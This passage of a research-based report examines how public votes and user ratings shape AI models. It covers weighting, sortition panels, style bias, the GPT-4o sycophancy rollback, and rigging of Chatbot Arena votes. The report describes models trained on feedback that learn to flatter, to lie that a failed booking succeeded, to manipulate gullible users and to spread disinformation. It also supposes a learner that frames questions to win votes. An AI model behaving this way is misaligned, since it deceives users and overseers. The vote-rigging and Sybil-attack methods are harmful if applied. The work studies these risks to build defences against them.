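*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a newer and larger study, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. Their preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which sells access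 to such participants, but PRISM also found that the choice of voters can change the ranking.

### Representative voters and a narrow ballot

Even perfectly representative voters can't choose a reply that no proposer has written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this problem for Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked one of four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. Two replies reflected opposite values (traditional and secular, or security and self-expression), the third balanced them, and the fourth was a model's ordinary answer.

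Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases on average. Asking for four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%.

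This also affected what a model could learn. Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour each set of values, with another model choosing the preferred replies. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, beat the untrained versions only about half the time. Those trained on replies that a single model had written to be diverse won about 70 to 90% of the time. Asking for replies that reflect different values therefore seems to add more variety than using proposers from several model families, which may add less than a developer expects.

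Meta used this method to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid participants in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single prompt. The typical participant held 26 conversations, and participants explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. A public vote could collect the same kind of information by asking some voters to return for many rounds and explain their votes.

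### Weighting the votes

When one group turns out more than another, a developer can give its members' votes less weight. Suppose a ballot has only two replies, frank and warm, and regular AI users make up 40% of the population but 80% of the 1,000 voters.

| Group | Share of population | Voters | Votes for frank | Weight per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 40% | 800 | 560 (70%) | 0.5 |
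| Everyone else | 60% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 3 |

The frank reply gets 620 votes and wins with 62%. Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the voters, so regular users get 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and everyone else gets 0.60/0.20 = 3. The weighted vote for the frank reply is then

560 × 0.5 + 60 × 3 = 460 out of 1,000

or 46%, and the warm reply wins. The same weights can go into training, where the developer multiplies each voter's contribution to the loss by that voter's weight. With the raw votes, the Bradley–Terry model puts the frank reply 0.49 ahead, but with the weighted votes it comes out 0.16 behind.

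Weighting makes the result less certain, because most of it now depends on 200 people. Survey researchers measure this with the effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn voters who would give an equally precise result:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500

The effective sample size is half the original. With ordinary sampling error, support for the frank reply could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 50%, so the warm reply is likely, but not certain, to be the winner.

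Extra votes help most when they come from the group that is underrepresented among voters. Another 400 regular users would raise the effective sample from 500 to only 517, while 400 people from the other group would raise it to 1,250. A developer with money for recruitment should spend it on the people who are not turning up. Weights also give people a reason to lie about who they are. In this example, a regular user who claims to belong to the other group gets six times as much influence, and anyone voting through false identities could gain the same advantage.

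The developer also has to choose which characteristics to weight by. PRISM and Petrova's study suggest that age, region and ethnicity can all matter, but weighting by several traits at once may leave only two or three voters in some groups. Petrova and colleagues dealt with this by estimating an overall score for each model and then adjusting it separately for age, ethnicity and politics, so that estimates for small groups also drew on the rest of the data. This method gives steadier results than weighting each small group by itself, but it is harder to explain to voters.

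### What weighting can't repair

Weighting relies on the voters in each group resembling the group's non-voters. Suppose the 200 people outside the regular users voted because they feel strongly that AI should be kind, and 60% of the others in their group would have preferred the frank reply. Support for frankness in the whole population would then be about 64%. The raw result of 62% was nearly right, but weighting changed it to 46% by giving unusual voters more influence. The developer can't detect this from the votes alone and would need to recruit some non-voters and ask them. Weighting also can't represent a group with no voters.

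People's standards may also change while the vote continues. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes saying that both answers were bad averaged 17.1%, and on the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. New voters cannot be the whole explanation, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. People who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote. Prompt language and difficulty did not explain the rise. The most likely reason is that better models had raised people's expectations.

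Voters' choices between answers were steadier, since the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The winner of each round in a developmental conversation may therefore be fairly safe from this problem, but the rule for rejecting every candidate is not, because voters could reject all the candidates more and more often even if the replies stay as good as before.

The researchers corrected for most of the change by estimating how much stricter voters had become on other unchanged pairs. This reduced the average rise for each model from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could similarly repeat a few old ballots every month to measure how voters' standards have changed.

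A representative electorate can also produce a ranking in which a large minority likes none of the top models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. If 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order, Bradley–Terry scores put a, b and c on top, the three that the minority ranks lowest. The paper also constructs a second population with the same result in every head-to-head contest, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Even with accurate weighting, a developer can't distinguish the two populations using only the totals for each pair.

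One proposed condition for a fair shortlist of k options is that no more than 1/k of people prefer the same excluded option to everything on the list. In the first population, a shortlist of a, b and c fails because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Haghtalab and colleagues designed a ranking method that comes close to meeting this condition. In tests based partly on LMArena data, it did better than Bradley–Terry scores, which sometimes failed the condition. The method needs several comparisons from each person, and more for a longer list. The condition is useful when the learner will read several replies or the developer is drawing up a shortlist. It doesn't help choose a single winner, because k is then 1 and any option meets the condition.

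### Training on a panel drawn by lot

A developer can draw a representative panel from the people who turn up, instead of weighting them all. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* with 1,394 of PRISM's participants. They set quotas so that a panel would match US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, allowing each share to differ from its target by up to a tenth. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

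Many different panels of 145 would have met them, so the researchers picked one by lottery. They set the odds with an algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies, which makes the least likely person's chance of selection as high as possible, then the next least likely person's, and so on. People with the same characteristics have the same chance.

The researchers used this lottery in two ways. In the Hard Panel method, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices. In the Soft Panel method, they kept everyone's choices and weighted each person by their chance of selection, so someone with an 80% chance counted four times as much as someone with a 20% chance. In both methods, they first averaged the loss over each person's comparisons so that people who made many comparisons did not dominate. Sana and colleagues proved that the Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel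 loss over all the panels the lottery could draw.

They then trained Llama models with DPO and tested them on 3,000 questions about 75 principles from the public exercise that Huang, Liao and colleagues had run. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the answers. Among models with 8 billion weights, the Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all participants in 61.8% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The Soft Panel model beat the all-participant model in only 52.0%. A model trained on PRISM's own representative US sample ranked between the two panel models, and the order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion weights.

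The large gap between the two methods is puzzling, because their training objectives are the same on average. The single panel may have been a lucky draw. The amount of data may also have mattered. The Hard Panel had 5,737 preference pairs and the full group had 57,750, but every model took the same number of training steps, so the Hard Panel model saw each pair about ten times as often. Shorter training for the models with less data narrowed the gaps slightly but did not change the order. The main comparison did not include a model trained on preferences from 145 people chosen without quotas, which would have shown more clearly how much representation contributed.

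The panel matched US adults on the quotas the researchers set, but they set none for location, and only 56 of the 145 members took part from the United States and 27 from the UK. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect substitutes for values and may miss important viewpoints. A developer who adds more quotas needs a larger pool of volunteers or must accept a smaller panel.

### Deciding who judges what

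A developer with representative voters can still influence the result by choosing which questions each person answers. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) call this *Feedback Gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. In their example, Alice and Bob each have time to judge one AI reply, either about health or about politics. Past answers suggest that Alice is more likely than Bob to call a health reply unsafe, and less likely to call a political reply unsafe. Both replies will probably pass if Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, but they are more likely to be called unsafe if the two swap tasks. Alice and Bob answer honestly and judge one reply each under both assignments.

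Liu and colleagues proved that whoever assigns pairs of replies to voters can sometimes reverse the majority's preference on every pair, even when everyone answers truthfully. In their constructed example of 27 people, a majority of 15 to 12 prefers the first of three replies to the second, the second to the third and the first to the third. Each person compares only one pair, and nine people judge each pair. The organiser can assign the pairs so that all three votes come out 6 to 3 in the opposite direction. To do this, the organiser would need to know in advance how people would answer, and real populations may offer much less room for manipulation.

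To see what was possible with real judgements, Liu and colleagues used existing ratings of chatbot conversations by 104 people. They simulated a process in which each person judged three of 104 conversations and three people judged each one, with fixed gender quotas. An algorithm used each person's past judgements to predict how they would judge the new conversations, then assigned conversations to people to produce as many verdicts of "unsafe" as possible. The researchers then trained a language model on the assigned people's real judgements to score the safety of other conversations.

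The model flagged 15.64% of new conversations as unsafe when tasks were assigned without regard to past judgements, and 72.37% when the algorithm assigned them. The size of this effect depended heavily on the data. With a different division of the same conversations into training and test sets, the rate rose only from 0% to 5.02%. In two tests on a larger collection of conversations, the rate rose by about 9 and 6 percentage points, and the second increase could have been due to chance.

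To shift the ratings, the algorithm needs data on which subjects make each person harsher. Each person's workload is fixed, so if someone is harsh about everything, that harshness enters the data whatever they are assigned. The researchers confirmed this with 48 people's ratings of hazards in road videos. Assignments designed to raise or lower the ratings produced models whose average scores differed by 7.04 points out of 100. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled each person's past ratings among the videos, keeping that person's overall mix of high and low ratings.

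Liu and colleagues tested a remedy on the same videos. They fixed half of the assignments in advance, using a rule that ignored people's judgements, and let the algorithm choose the rest. This reduced the difference from 7.04 to 2.76 points without collecting fewer ratings. They did not test this remedy on the safety model. They also tried making each person judge a set number of items from each subject area, which helped with the videos but showed no clear benefit for the chatbot conversations.

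If every voter in a round sees the same ballot, the developer cannot manipulate who sees which replies within that round. It can do so if it divides many rounds among different voters or asks each person to compare only some of the candidate replies. For example, a developer could invite people known to dislike criticism to the rounds about frankness and send everyone else to other rounds. It could then report a balanced electorate and still get a learner that avoids criticism. Drawing all the assignments at random would prevent the developer from choosing who votes on what, provided that nobody can repeat the draw until it gives a convenient result. The developer could also publish the assignment rule beforehand and record who received which ballot, so that an auditor can check the assignments as well as the number of votes each group cast.

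In an open vote, people can also create an imbalance by choosing which rounds to vote in. If people who dislike criticism vote mainly in the rounds about frankness, the overall list of voters may look representative even though the voters in those rounds are not. The developer should therefore calculate weights separately for each round, or at least for each subject.

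## What honest voters reward and what models learn from it

A representative group of sincere voters can still choose poor advice. They look at a few replies for a minute or two, often can't check the claims, and can't see what the model will learn from the winner. They therefore judge partly by a reply's length and layout, how confident it sounds, and whether it is enjoyable to read.

Suppose the warm reply in the short-story vote adds that most new writers who receive early criticism give up. A voter who believes this has a good reason to choose that reply, so a made-up claim would win as many votes as a true one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a small check of 50 conversations, in which 12 replies contained factual claims. Nine of those had at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two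 cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

Voters also want different things from replies on different subjects. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that Arena users with computing questions cared most about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and concision. For arts and humanities, engagement, creativity and humour counted for more, and accuracy came up less often than average. Advice about a short story probably belongs with the arts, so an entertaining reply might win the vote over a more useful one.

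Some voters do consider the quality of citations. *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on its site for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations, whereas Search Arena's users preferred answers with more citations whether or not the sources supported the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that people marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

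### Separating style from substance

In 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena tried to measure how much the look of an answer affects the vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains their method, style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, lists, headers or bold text. Each g is a number that shows how strongly that difference moves the vote. A computer finds the models' scores and the four g values together, from the same votes. The difference in length starts as

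(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes 20 extra tokens (short pieces of text) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, and 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale, where z = 1 means a difference of one standard deviation, a typical amount.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the odds that the longer one wins are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, so it gets 56% of the vote.

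A slight preference for longer replies creates only a mild bias on Arena, where a different visitor decides each contest. In a public round, everyone votes on the same replies, so majority voting can make that preference decisive. If 56% of 1,000 voters lean towards the longer of two equally good replies, it wins almost every time. The shorter reply would tie only if its substance alone would win it about 56% of the vote.

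More recent votes show that the effects vary. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare models that AI agents had trained, and estimated the same four values in two rounds of voting in October 2026.

| Votes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues, first round | 0.169 | 0.294 | −0.007 | 0.223 |
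| Huang, Wang and colleagues, second round | 0.394 | 0.222 | 0.117 | −0.007 |

The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so these estimates are rough, and the first value for length could be zero. At a value of 0.394, the longer answer would get 60% of the vote. *SciArena* reports a value of 0.141 for its own voters and 0.33 for Search Arena's.

Style control changes the rankings considerably. In 2024 it moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. It has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, but Arena stopped applying it to search models that August because style seemed to affect votes on them differently.

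*What Wins a Vote?* extends the method to about 137,000 votes from the French site and adds measures of language. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% better odds of winning, and a more varied vocabulary with 17% better odds. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking matched outside tests of ability no better than the original. Longer answers may be more complete, in which case adjusting for length also removes some real quality. The paper recommends publishing both rankings.

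Style control also needs many votes on many pairs of replies, so a developer could use it to correct the proposers' long-term records but not to establish who should have won a particular round. It is simpler to remove style differences beforehand by giving every proposer the same word limit and showing all replies as plain text. Formatting may matter less for advice than for technical questions. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that formatting was a factor far less often in PRISM, where many conversations were about values, than in general arena votes.

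A word limit doesn't stop a proposer from using an emotional or confident tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to sentiment because newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones.

Voters may also favor replies that fit what came before, a bias that could matter more in a long conversation. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into contests between two. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), models did better in these contests if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. Arena now corrects its scores for this advantage and for a preference for the answer on the left. A proposer that wins the first few rounds of a developmental conversation could gain a similar advantage, because its style would already fill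 the conversation.

### Choosing replies for the reaction they get

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) shows what selecting replies can do without changing a model's weights. The researchers took 3.1 million messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. They recorded how people had reacted to each one, for example whether they replied at all, wrote at least 20 words or sounded joyful, and trained classifiers to predict these reactions. For each test conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction.

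Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The lead in this table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage the ordinary one won. A language model counted the other traits, and its judgements matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Reaction sought | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
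| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Joy, in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that the first two signals favoured replies that provoked people into answering. The smaller differences may be due to chance, but people liked the 20-word signal's replies most even though more of them were unfriendly, so a preference vote would not have exposed the unfriendliness.

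The signal for joy and both signals for longer conversations made the bot ask more questions. Part of the increase came from the method itself, since choosing the reply to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability also raised the question rate, to 43%. Still, the bot could easily get an answer by asking a question, much as Evorus could easily get approval with stock phrases.

The choice of signal mattered a great deal. Using joy as the signal halved the share of controversial replies, and people still preferred the replies it produced. A developer who judges a public process by turnout or comments would be using something close to the worst signal in the table. The researchers also warn that a bot which avoids all controversy might avoid serious subjects.

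### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data may also have contributed.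 OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

OpenAI's tests before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial couldn't act as an independent check because, like the new reward signal, it mostly measured whether people liked the answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to hold back releases over behaviour problems even when the user trials look good.

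Voters in the short-story round have less to gain from flattery than ChatGPT users, who rate replies that may flatter them, because the advice these voters read is addressed to the learner. They might still favour replies that praise their own side's opinions. If the learner begins to write for the voters, it could also flatter them directly.

### Learning which users to please

Thumbs-up ratings can teach worse habits than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had already been trained to be safe. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, trained it on the conversations these users rated especially good or bad, and repeated the cycle.

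In one setting, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue, and the model learned to encourage it. In another, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the risks when someone was considering something harmful. These behaviors appeared within a few cycles. Results were similar with larger models of up to 27 billion weights.

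Not all real users would reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only 2% of users open to manipulation. Each user's background included hints about how gullible they were. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the gullible users while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

The remedies worked only in part. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the result but led it to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to notice.

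The experiment had no real users, and its simulated ones sometimes behaved unrealistically, but it helps separate two dangers for a public vote. A pooled vote protects well against targeting, because 2% of 1,000 voters is only 20 people, and a proposer can't write a different reply for each of them. Those 20 could decide a very close vote but not the original short-story round, which the frank reply won by 90 votes. That protection disappears if the developer also trains the learner on ratings from its individual users.

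Adding voters can't reduce the other danger, which is that they all have the same blind spot. In the booking setting, no user could see that the booking had failed. Voters in a developmental conversation similarly don't see how the learner later treats the people it advises.

### Models that compete for an audience

The proposers can learn from votes too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The training set for each task had 1,024 real products, candidates or news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages at a time. The researchers trained each model on the winning messages and, in the version shown here, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of the messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or harmful content.

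| Task and problem | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Problem before | Problem after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
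| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task, so competition doesn't always make a model less honest. But the problems grew in most cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. People who read only the winning message could not have caught either error.

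Real people also compared pairs of sales pitches from Llama and chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but it doesn't show whether people would have noticed the false ones.

*RSI Arena* used real votes to train AI assistants and then put the results to another vote. Ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each spent up to six days turning the same base model into an assistant. People compared the assistants at a conference and online. Each agent then received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it before people voted again. Both votes also included NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, as a fixed point of comparison.

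After adjusting for style, eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's in score, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind to 35 behind. On Arena's scale, this raised its expected share of votes against NVIDIA's assistant from 23% to 45% for answers of the same style. Its typical answer also grew from 61 tokens to 508. Each agent had extra training time as well as the votes, so the votes may not account for all of the gains.

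The gains in votes had no clear link to ability. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, and the assistants that gained most with voters were not the ones whose scores improved. One assistant, trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash, became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of such requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety, and people voting on ordinary questions have little chance to notice such a change. *Feedback Forensics* found that general arena votes did little to encourage less harmful replies, unlike the votes in PRISM and another preference dataset.

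This experiment is closer to the full process than the earlier ones, because the votes changed the models and people then voted on them again. However, it covered only one repetition, and the votes didn't determine what a model read next.

### Private tests and the dispute over Arena

A company can also raise its score without training on votes, by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025.

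The best of many scores is probably partly luck. If repeated scores for the same model have a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two will be about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. To test this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

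LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It rejected a simulated boost of 100 points because the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes add only about 11 points, and that this advantage fades to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any company could test several versions. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until they had enough new votes.

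The two sides are partly describing different effects. Fresh votes remove the luck, but not the advantage a company gains by testing many versions and finding the one voters really like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether this is a benefit depends on how well votes measure quality.

Proposers in a public round could do the same thing by drafting 50 replies, testing them on simulated voters and entering the most popular. No new votes come in after the round to correct its result. With 1,000 voters, luck plays only a small part, so this tactic would mainly fill the ballot with replies written to appeal to voters.

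*The Leaderboard Illusion* also examined what companies can gain by training on Arena's data. The researchers trained three versions of a model with 7 billion weights, varying the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version against a Llama model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena supplied 30% of the examples, and 49.9% when it supplied 70%. On MMLU, a separate test of knowledge, the score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

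LMArena objected that no people had voted in this test, so it didn't show a 112% gain on the leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the result still suggests that a company with Arena's data can learn what does well on Arena's prompts without making its model more knowledgeable. Having seen the questions before may also help a model score well, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. In a public process, proposers with access to past ballots would have a similar advantage, so the developer should give every proposer the same records.

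### When the crowd is right

Crowds still often agree with experts. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes that the original Chatbot Arena paper showed this for its votes. In *Search Arena*, three experts judged 100 pairs of answers and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random voting.

If voters who agree with the experts 68% of the time made their mistakes independently, a majority of 11 voters would side with the experts about 90% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 almost always would. But voters who share a taste for long answers, or who all believe the same false claim, make the same mistake, so a large vote makes the wrong result more certain.

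*RSI Arena* gives some idea of which questions suit a crowd. Voters' ratings of its assistants broadly matched the assistants' progress on standard tests, with a correlation of 0.73. The match was closest for WildBench, a set of chat requests graded by a language model (0.95), although that model may reward the same style that people like. The match did not hold for competition mathematics, where the top-scoring assistant ranked only eighth of ten with voters.

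Training on human preferences can also make models better in ways that people notice, as InstructGPT and the second round of *RSI Arena* show. Preferences are most useful when the reply contains what a person needs to judge it. Anyone can tell whether an explanation is clear or an answer has ignored the question, and someone who knows the subject can also spot errors. Votes are less reliable when an answer takes work to check, when the model has done something the voter can't see, or when the harm appears only later.

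In the short-story question, voters can tell which reply is clear and considerate, but they don't know what will help this writer improve. A developer could ask experts to check factual claims before the ballot opens, then show voters the experts' notes beside the replies. The public would then vote on what it is well placed to judge, such as how to weigh kindness against frankness.

### A learner that writes for its voters

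In all these experiments, people or simulated audiences judged a model's answers. In a developmental conversation, the learner also writes the message that opens each round, so it has some influence over the vote that will shape it. No experiment described here tested that influence, and its effects depend on how the developer uses the votes.

The wording of the opening message has the most direct effect. The learner could ask, "Should I be honest about the ending?" or "Should I risk discouraging her?" Both questions fit the case, but the first makes frankness attractive and the second makes it sound unkind. If the learner's weights stay fixed, it has no reward to pursue, but it can still infer what this public likes from earlier winning replies and phrase its questions to suit.

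Training can unintentionally strengthen the habit. A developer who fine-tunes the learner on whole conversations, keeping only those that voters liked, also trains it on the opening messages that led to popular rounds. If the developer records one preference pair for each vote, a round with 5,000 voters has five times the influence of a round with 1,000. Dramatic questions that attract many voters would then shape the learner more than dull but important ones. BlenderBot's results suggest that the learner might become more provocative, or simply ask more questions.

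The pressure may also teach a learner to explain its difficulties to the public in plain language, which would help voters choose well. But voters have only the learner's description to go by, so a misleading account of the problem causes trouble when it is more popular than an accurate one.

To guard against this, the developer can show voters the user's original request next to the learner's message, or have someone else write a neutral version of the question. The developer can give each round equal weight in training, however many people voted. The developer can also leave the opening messages out of the training text and train the learner only on its answers to users, which removes the direct reward for pleasing voters. The learner would still read every winning reply, and some of those may be written to please a crowd.

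## How a vote can be captured and how to defend it

Outsiders can take over a vote by adding votes. Suppose 1,000 honest voters split 520 to 480 between the frank reply and the warm one. Adding 41 votes for the warm reply, less than 4% of the new total, makes it win 521 to 520. An attacker who instead persuades supporters of the frank reply to switch needs only 21 of them, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

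One person can cast all 41 votes through false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. The attacker can set up the accounts once and reuse them in every close round.

The table shows how much difference they make, assuming the honest voters are a random sample of a large public choosing between two replies.

| Public support for the attacker's reply | Chance of winning a round of 1,000 honestly | Chance with 41 extra votes | Chance with 41 extra votes in a poll of 10,000 |
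|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 90% | 66% |
| 48% | 10% | 51% | under 1% |
| 45% | under 1% | 3% | under 1% |

When the public is evenly divided, the attacker wins about nine rounds in ten instead of five. The attacker's accounts matter much less in a single poll of 10,000 people, where a lead of 52% to 48% is 400 votes, compared with 40 in a poll of 1,000.

A series of rounds has other weaknesses. An attacker can stay out of rounds that are already going their way and concentrate on those with few voters. With 200 voters and a split of 104 to 96, nine extra votes reverse the result. The attacker can also use each published count to estimate how many accounts the next round might need. Because an early winner affects what later rounds are about, a few early wins can matter more than many late ones. The developer can spend weeks checking the votes from a large poll before acting on them, but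 a live conversation has usually moved on by then.

A large lead makes a vote harder to capture. The frank reply won the original four-way vote by 90 votes, so an attacker would have needed 91 more votes to make the warm reply win, or 261 more to make the cautious one win.

### Rigging a leaderboard

The best measurements of vote rigging come from simulations of Chatbot Arena. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated what an attacker would need to do to move a chosen model up the rankings. Because the site hides the models' names, the attacker must first work out which model wrote an answer. Given suitable prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with over 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models tested.

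The attacker then needs roughly a thousand votes. Moving one of the top five models up one place took 322 to 1,236 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127. But the chosen model appeared in only a small share of contests, so the attacker had to start about 206,000 of them to cast those 3,127 votes. On a site with no defences, the attack would cost about 440 dollars, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Chatbot Arena already had some defences, and its operators knew of no real attempt to rig the rankings.

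*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a model's rank by voting even in contests that don't include it. Bradley–Terry scores connect all the models, so a vote between two rivals can move a third model up or down. With 20,000 votes, an attacker who voted strategically in every contest raised a model by about ten places on average, while one who targeted only the model's own contests raised it by four. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are competing. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the attacker used a classifier to guess which models were competing, the average gain was five places with the full voting records and three with only the published scores.

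Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, although their main tests used 20,000. They count every contest the attacker enters, whereas the estimate of a thousand by Huang and colleagues counts only the contests in which the attacker votes.

Fleisig and colleagues compared three ways to capture a vote, using about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. In strategic voting, people vote against their real preferences to help a favoured model. In strategic prompting, they vote honestly but ask only the kinds of question that the favoured model answers well, such as questions in a language that its rivals handle badly. In strategic nomination, someone enters copies of a model that the favoured model beats more often than its rivals do.

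| Method | What the attacker adds | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
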